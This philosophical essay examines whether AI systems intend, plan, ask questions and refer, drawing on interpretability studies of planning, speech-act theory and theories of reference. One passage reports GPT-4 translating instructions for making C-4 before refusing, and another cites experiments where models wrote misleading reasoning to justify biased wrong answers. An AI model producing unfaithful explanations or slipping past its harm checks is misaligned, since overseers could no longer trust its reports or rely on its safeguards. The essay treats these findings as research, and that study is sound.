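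The result for the vase is the same if the robot isn't indifferent to it. Suppose the robot loses 2 points if the vase breaks. The short route is then worth 7, still more than the long route's 6. If the vase were going to break anyway, the long route would fall to 4 and the short route would remain at 7. The robot foresees the damage and would prefer to avoid it, but breaks the vase without intending to. This doesn't settle whether anyone is responsible for the damage.

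An action with several purposes needs a more careful test. Suppose the robot carries two parcels. Each delivery earns 5 points and the trip loses 4, so going is worth 6. If one parcel were going to arrive anyway, staying put would be worth only 5, and the robot would still go. The same is true of the other parcel, so the simple test implies that the robot intends neither delivery. Halpern solves this by considering sets of outcomes, as do Ward and colleagues. If both parcels were going to arrive anyway, staying put would be worth 10 and the robot would stay, so it intends both deliveries. Both accounts require the smallest set that works, because otherwise one could add the broken vase to the set and count it as intended too.

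The answer can also depend on which alternatives one considers. If the long route is the only alternative, the parcel arrives either way, so the robot takes the short route intending only to save time. Halpern accepts this and suggests comparing an action with doing nothing, or with what others would expect the agent to do, but he doesn't think there is always one right comparison.

The case is harder when the damage is useful. Suppose the robot reaches a locked door and knocks over a vase because the crash will bring someone to open it. This is worth 9 points, and waiting quietly is worth 0. If the vase were going to crash to the floor anyway, waiting would be worth 10 and the robot would wait instead, so it intends the crash. Whether it also intends the vase to break depends on its model of the world. If the model has separate variables for the noise and the damage, the robot doesn't intend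 the damage, because guaranteeing only the damage would not get the door opened. If one variable covers both, it does. Halpern finds the same thing in a version of the trolley problem where a runaway trolley, diverted onto a side track, stops before killing five people only because it hits a man there. Someone who diverts the trolley intends to hit the man, but whether they intend his death depends on whether the model separates the two. Halpern thinks a model that doesn't separate them is appropriate if the person can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

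The test therefore depends on how the system represents its situation, which engineers often can't determine. Ward and colleagues also offer a version that uses only behaviour, in which an observer arranges for the outcome to happen anyway and sees whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the original CoinRun player, it took the coin and still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, at least by itself, its reason for running there.

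They then tried the test on the language model GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it gave hints about a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped if the user mentioned a banana at the start, but continued if the user mentioned an apple instead. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and not merely to name a fruit.

In another trial, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that gave instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so the test implies that it had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On either explanation, the added sentence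 did more than guarantee the outcome. The same problem arises generally when language models are tested through their prompts, because a sentence that fixes one fact also changes the text in other ways.

The test also does not measure commitment. The chess program retreats its bishop from b5 but would castle if the bishop were safe anyway, so by this test it intends to save the bishop, even though it discards its plans after every move. Ward and colleagues explicitly distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from an intention for the future.

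### Looking for plans inside trained networks

An engineer can print out the search tree of a chess program or the list of intentions in a belief-desire-intention program, but a trained network contains only numbers. Researchers often begin with a probe, a small trained model like the one that reconstructed the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activity. The network may not use the information that a probe finds, so they then have to alter the activity and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they copy some of the activity from one run into a run on a different input. In steering, they add a fixed pattern to the activity.

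An early result came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a network with a search. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, which can propose a move without searching. The network keeps largely separate activity for each square of the board. In puzzles that required looking ahead, they found that activity on certain squares where later moves would occur was unusually important to the network's choice of first move. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

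In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found a more complete plan in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The network had learned from rewards alone, with no built-in search procedure or model of the game. Using probes on the network's activity, the researchers could read, for each square, the direction in which the player would later step onto it or push a box from it. Together these directions formed routes, which the network built up over several rounds of computation, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different route, they could make the player follow it. The network also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving, and it acquired this ability in training at about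 the same time as the plans. This fits the definition of a plan well, because the network represents a series of its own steps and that representation guides what it does.

### Planning a rhyme

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, even though it produces one token at a time. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, its activity already included a pattern for "rabbit". When they suppressed this pattern, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted a pattern for "green", the line ended in "green", although it didn't rhyme.

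The change from "like a starving" to "a powerful" matters as much as the change of rhyme. A model could start the second line with no rhyme in mind and look back at "grab it" only when it needed a last word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore set two conditions for planning:

- forward planning: the model has a representation of a later word, and that representation causes it to produce the word;
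- backward planning: the same representation also causes it to write earlier words that prepare for the later one.

They looked for both in five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a" for the right reason, a model has to have already selected "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, and it had an internal feature for "accountant" before it wrote the article. Switching such features off made the correct "an" less likely. Making them five times stronger in cases where a model had failed made "an" more likely, even in some of the models that usually got it wrong.

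Hanna and Ameisen tested whether "accountant" raises the probability of "an" simply because the two words often occur together. When they strengthened the "accountant" features while holding all the others fixed, the effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". In another test, though, steering with the planning features often made the models write the planned word but seldom the matching article. There is therefore some evidence for backward planning, but it is not very strong and concerns planning only one word ahead.

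Couplets gave less evidence of planning. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another couplet, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The middle of the second line often changed too, but it did not prepare for the new rhyme. When they removed the last word and had the steered model supply it again, the new rhyme was no more likely after the new wording than after the old. Near the end of the second line, the models usually retrieved the rhyme sound from the first. In a few cases, a feature for a particular word did seem to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

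Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion. They note that Anthropic's evidence was a few persuasive examples from a closed model, which outsiders can't reproduce, and they tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To make a steering pattern, they averaged a model's activity over many lines that end in one rhyme and subtracted the average for lines that end in another. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

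To test whether the words in the middle of a line led up to the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the word came from the intended rhyme family more often than chance, and at about the same rate for steered lines as for ordinary ones. When the models answered questions, steering them from an answer like "eye" to one like "heart" made them more likely to write "a" and less likely to write "an".

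Both groups tested Qwen-3 models, so the choice of model alone can't explain their disagreement. But they measured different things. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line contains any trace of its rhyme once the first line is gone, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the new wording makes the new rhyme easier to reach. A weak trace could pass the first test and fail the second. The trace may also come partly from meaning. Words that rhyme with "night" include "light" and "bright", so a pattern averaged over such lines might make a model write about light, which would lead to the rhyme without any planning for a sound. It seems safe to say that these models carry information about the rhyme through the line and that this information has some influence on the words along the way. It is less clear that they regularly build a line to reach a chosen word.

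*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a model can hold information without using it. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyming word of a couplet from the model's activity at the line break, before the second line began. Probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies in ordinary prose, but did much better in couplets. In the largest model of each of three families, activity at the line break held clearly more information about the rhyme than activity at the next position.

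Ma and Rui then patched in the activity from a line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activity at the line break alone produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in the other models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those models had the information at the line break but took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. In Gemma, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the parts of a network that copy information from earlier positions in the text. Patching only the path through these five heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time.

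The 63% comes from five pairs of lines, with a plausible range of 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also measured only the final rhyme. They call the line break in Gemma a planning site, but their experiment doesn't show that activity there shapes the words leading up to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues come closer to showing this for the same model, because steering it at the line break produced similar results on their measures to steering it at the last word.

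### Whether representing a step is intending it

A network can represent a future step without intending it. A representation that has no effect on what a system does can't be part of its intention, and the models that ignored the line break had representations of this kind. Hanna and Ameisen add that a probe could predict the future output of a model that only ever wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although writing that series takes no planning.

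A representation can also affect behaviour without being an intention. The program that castled represented a rook taking its queen, and this changed its move, but it did not intend to lose the queen. Any network that looks ahead in chess has to represent its opponent's best replies as well as its own moves. Representing an intended step should lead the system to choose actions that bring it about, whereas representing a threat should lead it to choose actions that prevent it. The Sokoban player's routes pass this test, since putting a different route into its activity makes it follow that route. So does "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where substituting another word changes the earlier words as well.

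Bratman would want more evidence before calling this an intention. The pattern for "rabbit" could be one candidate among several, much as a person might consider a rhyme before settling on one. The model switched to "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", but it could have done so whether "rabbit" was a candidate or a settled choice. One test would be to force an awkward word into the middle of the line and see whether the model works its way back to "rabbit" or takes whatever rhyme is now nearest. Another would be the test for intended effects. If the prompt said that somebody else would supply the last word, a model that had chosen "like a starving" to prepare for "rabbit" should no longer have the same reason to write it.

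A language model has one kind of stability that the simple chess program lacks. Its activity at the line break stays available while it writes the second line, and in Gemma2 9B Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line at every later token. In the four couplets they examined, patching these two heads reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering. But the model can't revise that earlier activity and can only give it less weight later. The rhyme therefore persists for a different reason from a person's intention to paint the kitchen, which she could reconsider but doesn't.

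Plans in text can be revised and read by anyone, but they may not be what drives the action. Maar and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers. The models often wrote out reasoning that supported the wrong answer, as if the reasoning had led them there. The same thing happens in newer models trained to reason at length. Such text is more like a justification than a plan, and Maar and colleagues point out that the model must already have been considering the answer before it wrote the reasoning. If there was a real plan, it was in the model's internal activity.

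Written plans may still guide what a model does, because once it has written a step, that step is part of its input and can affect every later token. Researchers can test this by changing the text, which is much easier than patching a network. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did so in 2023 by cutting models' reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. They found that how much the final answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly from task to task.

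The same experiment would work on a language-model agent that keeps a list of steps in a file while it repairs software. Suppose the fourth step is to run the tests, and someone deletes that line while the agent is on step two. If the agent then skips the tests, the list was guiding it. If it still runs them, something else led it to do so, perhaps a habit from training or a plan it had never written down.

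## Asking a question and referring to a thing

Suppose the agent that repairs software stops and writes, "Which database should I change, the old one or the new one?" Its user replies, "the new one", and the agent goes back to work. Anyone who knows English can say what the agent's sentence means. That doesn't settle whether the agent asked anything by writing it, since the same sentence could appear in a grammar exercise, where nobody wants to know about a database. The user's reply also raises the questions of which database the words "the new one" refer to and which one the user was referring to.

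The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three kinds of act that people perform with words, and Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, applies these distinctions to language models. Someone who says "Your hat is on fire" performs a locutionary act by producing a meaningful sentence. In saying it, she also informs the hearer about his hat, which is an illocutionary act, like promising, warning or asking. If the hearer panics, she has also performed the perlocutionary act of alarming him. She can inform him simply by using the right words in the right setting, as long as he understands them, but whether she alarms him depends on how he reacts. A machine might perform locutionary acts without the other two kinds, so its words could have meaning even if it never asked or told anyone anything.

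### What asking requires

An interrogative sentence is a grammatical form, while requesting information is something a person does. People can say "Who cares?" without asking anything, and "Tell me your name" requests information with an imperative. A request for information doesn't require curiosity, since a teacher who asks a pupil "What is seven times eight?" already knows the answer.

Wanting to know is an attitude, and the philosopher Jane Friedman treats wondering and curiosity as attitudes to questions rather than propositions. Someone can wonder where her keys are without believing or hoping that they are in any particular place. Friedman also argues that something is wrong with inquiring into a question while believing that one has the answer. A teacher who asks a question she can already answer doesn't make this mistake, because she requests an answer without wondering what it is.

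A machine that asks a question because it wants to know the answer needs some grasp of its own ignorance. McCarthy pointed out that if people are asked whether the president is sitting or standing right now, they can say that they don't know and that thinking harder won't help. Lacking a belief is not enough. McCarthy's thermostat has no beliefs about the battle of Waterloo, but it doesn't believe that it lacks them, so it could never have a reason to ask about the battle.

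### What an answer is worth

Decision theory gives one such reason. The value of an answer is the result a machine can expect if it chooses after hearing the answer, minus the result it can expect if it chooses now.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, and a machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the left door and 0.4 to the right. If it chooses now, it should pick the left door, and its expected winnings are 0.6. If it can first ask someone who knows where the prize is and will answer truthfully, its expected winnings are 1, so the answer is worth 0.4.

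Now suppose the informant is right only 80% of the time, whichever door hides the prize.

| Where the prize is | What the informant says | Probability | Prize if the machine follows the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | Left | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 1 |
| Left | Right | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0 |

The machine can now expect 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8, so the answer is worth 0.2. If the answer is "right", the machine should choose the right door even though it first favoured the left, because 0.32 is more than 0.12. If the informant were correct only 60% of the time, both of those numbers would be 0.24. Switching doors would then be no better than staying with the left one, so the answer would be worth nothing.

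The test for intended effects also works here. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 0.05. Asking the 80% reliable informant is then worth 0.75, compared with 0.6 for not asking, so the machine asks. If the informant were going to speak anyway, keeping quiet would be worth 0.8 and the machine would not ask. It therefore asks in order to get the answer. An online form that requests a customer's date of birth even when the company already has it on file fails this test. The machine at the doors uses the answer only to get the prize, but people often ask questions in the same way. A passenger who asks which platform her train leaves from usually wants to know only so that she can catch it.

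In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied whether language-model agents ask for information they need. They removed some details from descriptions of real software faults and had another model, which could see the full description, play the user. Agents that interacted with this user repaired more faults than agents that had only the incomplete description. But the models had trouble telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones. They were better at using an answer than at recognising that they needed one, and McCarthy's point concerns the latter. Newer agents may be better at both.

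### The chat game

Frankish doesn't think that chat models ask questions at all, although he is generous to them in other ways. He assumes that having a belief is a matter of being disposed to respond in the right ways, and he grants that by this standard chat models have a great many beliefs. In one trial he asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also answered that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that an admirer who wanted to see where he was married should go there. Frankish argues that one could have predicted these answers only by ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. (In another trial, it said Paris.)

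Frankish is much less willing to ascribe desires to a chat model. Someone taking the intentional stance ascribes to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People want to inform and persuade one another because they are social creatures who need cooperation, but a chat model has no needs that informing anyone would meet. Frankish compares it to a chess computer, which has no use for fun or company either. The simplest desire that explains the computer's moves is a desire to play chess. He proposes that a chat model likewise wants only to play the chat game, in which a single player receives text from an unknown source and has to produce replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On this account, ChatGPT said "Berdychiv" because it believed this was a good move, and it never asserts, advises, warns or asks.

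One could interpret people as playing the chat game too. Frankish replies that this might work if we had only their words to go on, but that people also do many other things that fit with what they say. This reply is reasonable for a model that only chats, but it doesn't cover the agent that asked about the databases. If we say that the agent asked because it had to find out which database to change, we can predict that it will change the new one after hearing the answer. We can't predict what it will do to either database if we say only that it made a good move in the chat game. Frankish could still object that the agent has no needs, but he ascribes a desire to play chess to a computer that has none, so a system can have at least some desires without needs.

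Even a player of the chat game can have a reason to ask a question. Suppose someone asks a chat model for the main themes of *Tom Jones*, which could mean an eighteenth-century novel or an album by the Welsh singer. A player who wants to give a relevant reply would do better to find out which. Frankish allows the model to have further desires that serve its desire to play, though he has in mind desires to produce particular texts. If the model writes "Do you mean the novel?" only when the context leaves this unclear, and adapts its next reply to the answer, there seems to be no reason to exclude a desire to find out. His account fits better when a model ends a reply with "How has your day been?" and the answer doesn't affect anything it writes later.

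### How a name reaches its bearer

Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail through sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has no connection with him, so it has not drawn him. It would not have referred to him even if its trail had spelled his name. To refer to something, a machine would need the kind of connection with it that the ant lacks.

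According to an older theory, a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. Saul Kripke objected in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein, and says something false about him. In Kripke's alternative picture, somebody gives a thing its name in a "baptism", other people pick up the name and pass it on, and a later speaker refers to the thing because a chain of uses leads back to it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) infers that nobody could find out what "Paris" refers to by examining only the person who says it, or only the computations inside a machine that produces it.

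People also rely on experts to determine what their words refer to. In another of Putnam's examples, a speaker can't tell an elm from a beech. If he points to an elm and says "This is a beech", he has still said something false, because his word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

Views like these, on which reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, are called externalist. But Kripke also required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains why with the case of a man who names his dog after Castro. The man got the name from people talking about the Cuban leader, so the chain of uses leads back to Castro, but the man now uses it for his dog.

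Kripke also distinguished what a word refers to from what its speaker refers to. In his example, two people see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones, and agree that Jones is raking leaves. The name "Jones" still refers to Jones, but in a sense both speakers are referring to Smith.

### Whether text alone can supply reference

A language model that learns only from text has never seen Churchill or an elm. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they understand as a relation between words and something outside language.

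"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It copes with small talk, but then the islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no useful reply, because it has never connected these words with bears or sticks.

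As a prediction about language models, this has not held up. Current models can give sensible advice about bears because their training text contains far more about bears and sticks than two islanders would ever send each other. But Bender and Koller's conclusion is about what such a system could learn in principle, so good advice about bears doesn't by itself refute it.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, respond to a related argument. They ask whether a model's words bear the right relation to the world, and leave open whether the model has learned what that relation is. In their example, Luke knows of the mathematician Peano only from a sentence that wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, although his only real belief about Peano is true of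 Gödel. He refers to Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

A language model trained on the same sentence could produce it too. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the model's input consists of strings that people have used to refer to things, and that this history fixes what the words refer to whether or not the model has any access to it. Whether the model refers therefore depends on whether it belongs to the community, as Luke does and the ant does not. They do not claim to have proved that it does, but they take models' ordinary way of talking as some evidence. This is slightly odd evidence for externalists, since the ant's trail could look just as ordinary. The training seems a better reason to include the model. A model writes "Peano" because people wrote it, whereas the ant's trail has nothing to do with anyone's use of the name.

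Kripke's requirement that a speaker have an intention is more of a problem. Mandelkern and Linzen show that Luke's case refutes a strong version, which requires a speaker to intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs. It doesn't refute a weaker version, which requires her only to intend to use the name as others do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) relies on this difference. People can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature, so one can accept externalism and still hold that a machine without intentions cannot refer.

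Grindrod looks for a theory of reference that does not require intentions. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that each name comes with a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers of the practice know the bearer directly and can add to the information. Consumers rely on information from producers, as everyone alive does with "Aristotle", but they still use the name in the full sense. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers, because their training gives them the information associated with a name and they can use it flexibly.

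Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, partly to settle which practice they are taking part in when several people share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what is said later in a conversation can settle which practice it is. That might work if a chat about Tom Jones soon turns to his concerts, but not if it ends after an ambiguous sentence.

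A word can, it seems, refer to something even when whatever produced it had no intentions. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. But no one would say that the copier itself is referring to anyone, so a speaker may still need the intention Kripke describes in order to refer.

### Names that a model makes up

Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) is the source of the photocopier example. It examines the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written but has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own. If this view is right, any meaning in a model's text must come from meaningful text that people produced.

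A model writes many sentences that nobody has written before, so copying alone cannot explain their meaning. Lederman and Mahowald begin with a machine that picks single words at random from its training text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet. But if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because only luck put those words together. They then describe a program that takes a sentence and replaces any name in it with another. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false, but meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. A language model does something similar on a larger scale. It writes intelligible sentences because its training text consisted of such sentences, and it would write gibberish if it had learned from gibberish.

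This explains most of a model's output without assuming that the model has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald think the explanation fails for names the model makes up. They told GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, grew paranoid, and was executed in the reaction that ended the Terror. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. If so, the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training text, where nobody called Robespierre by that name. On the standard theory of how names begin, a person who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. They conclude that such cases are some evidence that language models have intentions.

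"Marion Starlight" may not refer to Robespierre. His ally Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and went to the guillotine with him. GPT-4 may have written things that fit a revolutionary of that kind without referring to either man. One could test this by having the model continue the text many times and name the person at the end. If it sometimes named Saint-Just, the earlier text would not have determined whom the name referred to.

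Their other example avoids this difficulty. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and describes the picture using those names. Suppose it draws a house and calls the chimney "Bolo". The sentence "Bolo is to the left of the door" is then true or false depending on the picture, and no earlier text refers to that chimney, because the model has just drawn it.

Someone who denies that the model has intentions can still look for a human intention that explains how its words refer to things. Lederman and Mahowald consider several people who might have that intention.

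People rated the model's replies in training, and their ratings may have aligned its words with human purposes. But models without this training also write text that seems meaningful, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that these models could coin names as well.

The user who wrote the prompt may have intended the new name, "Marion Starlight", to refer to the person the model describes. Lederman and Mahowald answer that the name would still refer if the same prompt came from a machine that picks words at random. Their own view that a random string of words means nothing as a whole weakens this argument. On that view, the model would be carrying out a request that nobody had made, and it isn't obvious what a name in its reply would refer to.

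A name might refer to whatever a sensible reader would take it to refer to. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising of these options, but they think it counts too many things as referring. They imagine a frog whose croak sounds like "rain" and that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain. A listener could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog has not said an English word.

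**The model's creators.** Wheeler's *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the names ChatGPT uses refer to things because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers. Similarly, a thermometer's display can refer to a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended the numbers to work that way. Wheeler compares ChatGPT to his bank's computer. He and his son share a first name and an email account, and the computer sends them messages addressed to "Samuel". Each message is about one of them in particular, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either when the computer sent it. The bank's general purposes and the form each man filled in determine which one.

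Wheeler prefers this to the causal chain because he thinks training breaks the chain. He is replying to Steffen Koch, who argued in 2025 that a model's design fills the role of Kripke's intention, since developers build models to use words as their training text does. Wheeler objects that training uses text only as data about which words follow which, like someone counting how often philosophers write "and". But training produces a machine that writes the same words again, not just a number as a count does. A photocopier's copies still refer, even though it responds only to light and dark. Wheeler also cites ChatGPT's account of how it works, but this is weak support because, according to its replies to him, it was repeating public documentation and could not observe its own workings.

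His appeal to design is more useful for new names, which have no chain to inherit from. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other as a tool for measuring how probable sentences are. They find it odd that only the first team's model would produce meaningful text. This is less odd than they suggest, because both models would still inherit the meanings of ordinary words and would differ only in whether the names they coin have meaning.

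Grindrod's other theory, which comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, does not require intentions. Millikan holds that people keep reproducing a word because its past uses were useful to speakers and hearers, and that this history gives each new use a function. A word's function does not help explain the shape of an ant's trail, but Grindrod argues that it helps explain why a language model writes the word, because training makes the model sensitive to whatever led people to use it.

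A new name has no such history, but the ways of introducing names do. Millikan's best-known example is the honeybee's dance, whose features correspond to where the nectar is. A dance can indicate a patch of flowers that no bee has danced about before, because the correspondence between dances and locations is already established. "Call the chimney Bolo" might likewise introduce a new name through an established way of naming things.

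A simple program supports this suggestion. It draws three circles of different sizes, makes up a name such as "Zorb" from random syllables, and prints "Zorb is the largest circle". If it then prints "Zorb is on the left", that sentence seems to be true or false of a particular circle. Few people would say the program intended anything. Its programmer intended whatever name it made up to refer to the largest circle, but she never thought of the name or saw the circle. No single programmer wrote the pattern a language model uses to introduce names, but many writers used that pattern in the training text. If "Zorb" does refer to the circle, coining a name does not by itself show that a machine has intentions.

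Looking inside the model would give better evidence, as it did for rhymes. While the model writes the first facts about Marion Starlight, researchers could look for activity that represents Robespierre and replace it with activity that represents Danton, who was guillotined some months earlier. If the model then changed the manner and date of Starlight's death to match Danton's, and named Danton at the end, it would have been using the name to refer to a particular man from the start.

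## Referring to oneself

A machine that can refer to Robespierre, or to a chimney it has just drawn, may still be unable to refer to itself the way people do. A program can contain or print its own code, and a system can record its own states, but neither ability amounts to knowing that the code or record is about oneself.

Printing one's own code is mostly a trick of layout. Consider this instruction:

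> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A computer that carries out the instruction *Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* prints the instruction itself. Programmers have written self-printing programs this way in many languages. Such a program handles its own text as it would any other. If the quotation marks contained a soup recipe, it would print the recipe twice in the same way.

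A laptop that measures its battery and shuts down at 3% acts on a record of its own state. Yet if an engineer wired the sensor to another laptop's battery, the first laptop would shut down when that battery ran low, because it has no way to represent the difference between its own battery and another.

The philosopher John Perry shows what is missing with a story about himself in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail grew thicker each time he went round the counter, and he finally realised that the sugar was coming from his own cart.

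Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and that belief was about Perry. Sider points out in *Perry on the Essential Indexical* that something in Perry's beliefs must have changed, because he stopped following the trail. Perry would express the new belief as "I am making a mess", and no name or description seems able to replace the "I". "John Perry is making a mess" would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry. He could even have seen himself in a mirror with the leaking bag, thought "that man is making a mess", and walked on because he didn't realize he was that man.

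Some philosophers deny that "I" is special here, since Lois Lane has similar trouble with "Superman" and "Clark Kent". Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are essential indexicals, at least in the sense he originally meant. His story is useful for thinking about machines because the realisation let information he already had about the torn sack guide what he did with his own cart.

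Suppose the robots in a warehouse share a list of faults, and a new entry reads "Robot 7 is leaking oil". Robot 7 reads the entry and sets off to find robot 7. The entry is about the robot itself, but the robot is in the same position as Perry on his way round the counter. If it compares the number in the entry with its own and finds that they match, it can stop searching, and it doesn't need an inner word "I" to do so. Whether the comparison amounts to knowledge is debatable, but it ends the robot's search as self-knowledge ended Perry's.

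### What a language model's "I" picks out

In English, "I" normally refers to whoever is speaking or writing, so what a chat model's "I" refers to depends on who or what, if anything, is speaking.

Before language models are trained as assistants, they rarely use "I" to refer to an AI. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that Pythia-410M, a model trained only to predict text, called itself an AI in the first person in 62 of 42,500 sampled continuations (0.15%). OLMo, another such model, did so more often, but 74% of those cases came when the prompt asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. OLMo referred to AIs in the third person in 29% of its continuations. Further training as an assistant reversed the balance between first and third person by a factor of thirty.

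Suppose one trained model is serving a thousand conversations, a hundred on each of ten servers. Between replies, one conversation moves from a server in New York to one in Texas and then to one in California.

| Candidate for "I" | The thousand conversations | The conversation that moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trained weights (the numbers that training sets) | One speaker | The same speaker throughout |
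| The copy running on one server | Ten speakers | Three speakers in turn |
| The conversation | A thousand speakers | One speaker |
| The character | One or a thousand, depending on whether the same character in two conversations is the same speaker | One speaker, unless the character changes |

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the weights as the thing a user talks to. The model they define is an abstract function, which need not be running anywhere. Unlike a participant, it doesn't change during a conversation, and when it runs, its behavior varies so much between conversations that no coherent description fits it. The copy on one server is also a poor candidate, because it takes part in a hundred unrelated conversations at once, and a user whose conversation moved across three servers would be talking to three different things without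 noticing.

Chalmers concludes that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes his comparison with an online shopping cart. Machines around the world may implement the cart, but the customer still has one cart with the same items in it. Like the bishop in the chess program, the cart has no fixed place in the hardware.

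Sometimes the model changes too, for instance when a company's system sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower one. Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same thing, which he calls a thread. In the definition Congdon quotes, a thread is a series of stretches of processing. Each stretch receives the conversation so far from the one before it, as its memory.

Beckmann and Butlin object that a model carries forward more than the text of a conversation. It also stores internal activity for every token it reads or writes, and later tokens draw on this activity. A different model can't use it, so it has to read the whole conversation and build its own. Suppose a different model takes over after Claude has written "His hunger", with "rabbit" already represented as the rhyme. The new model receives the two words but not the plan, and may end the line with "habit".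 Beckmann and Butlin infer that such a conversation contains two minds in succession. When the same model moves to another server, it rebuilds almost exactly the same activity, so they see no comparable break.

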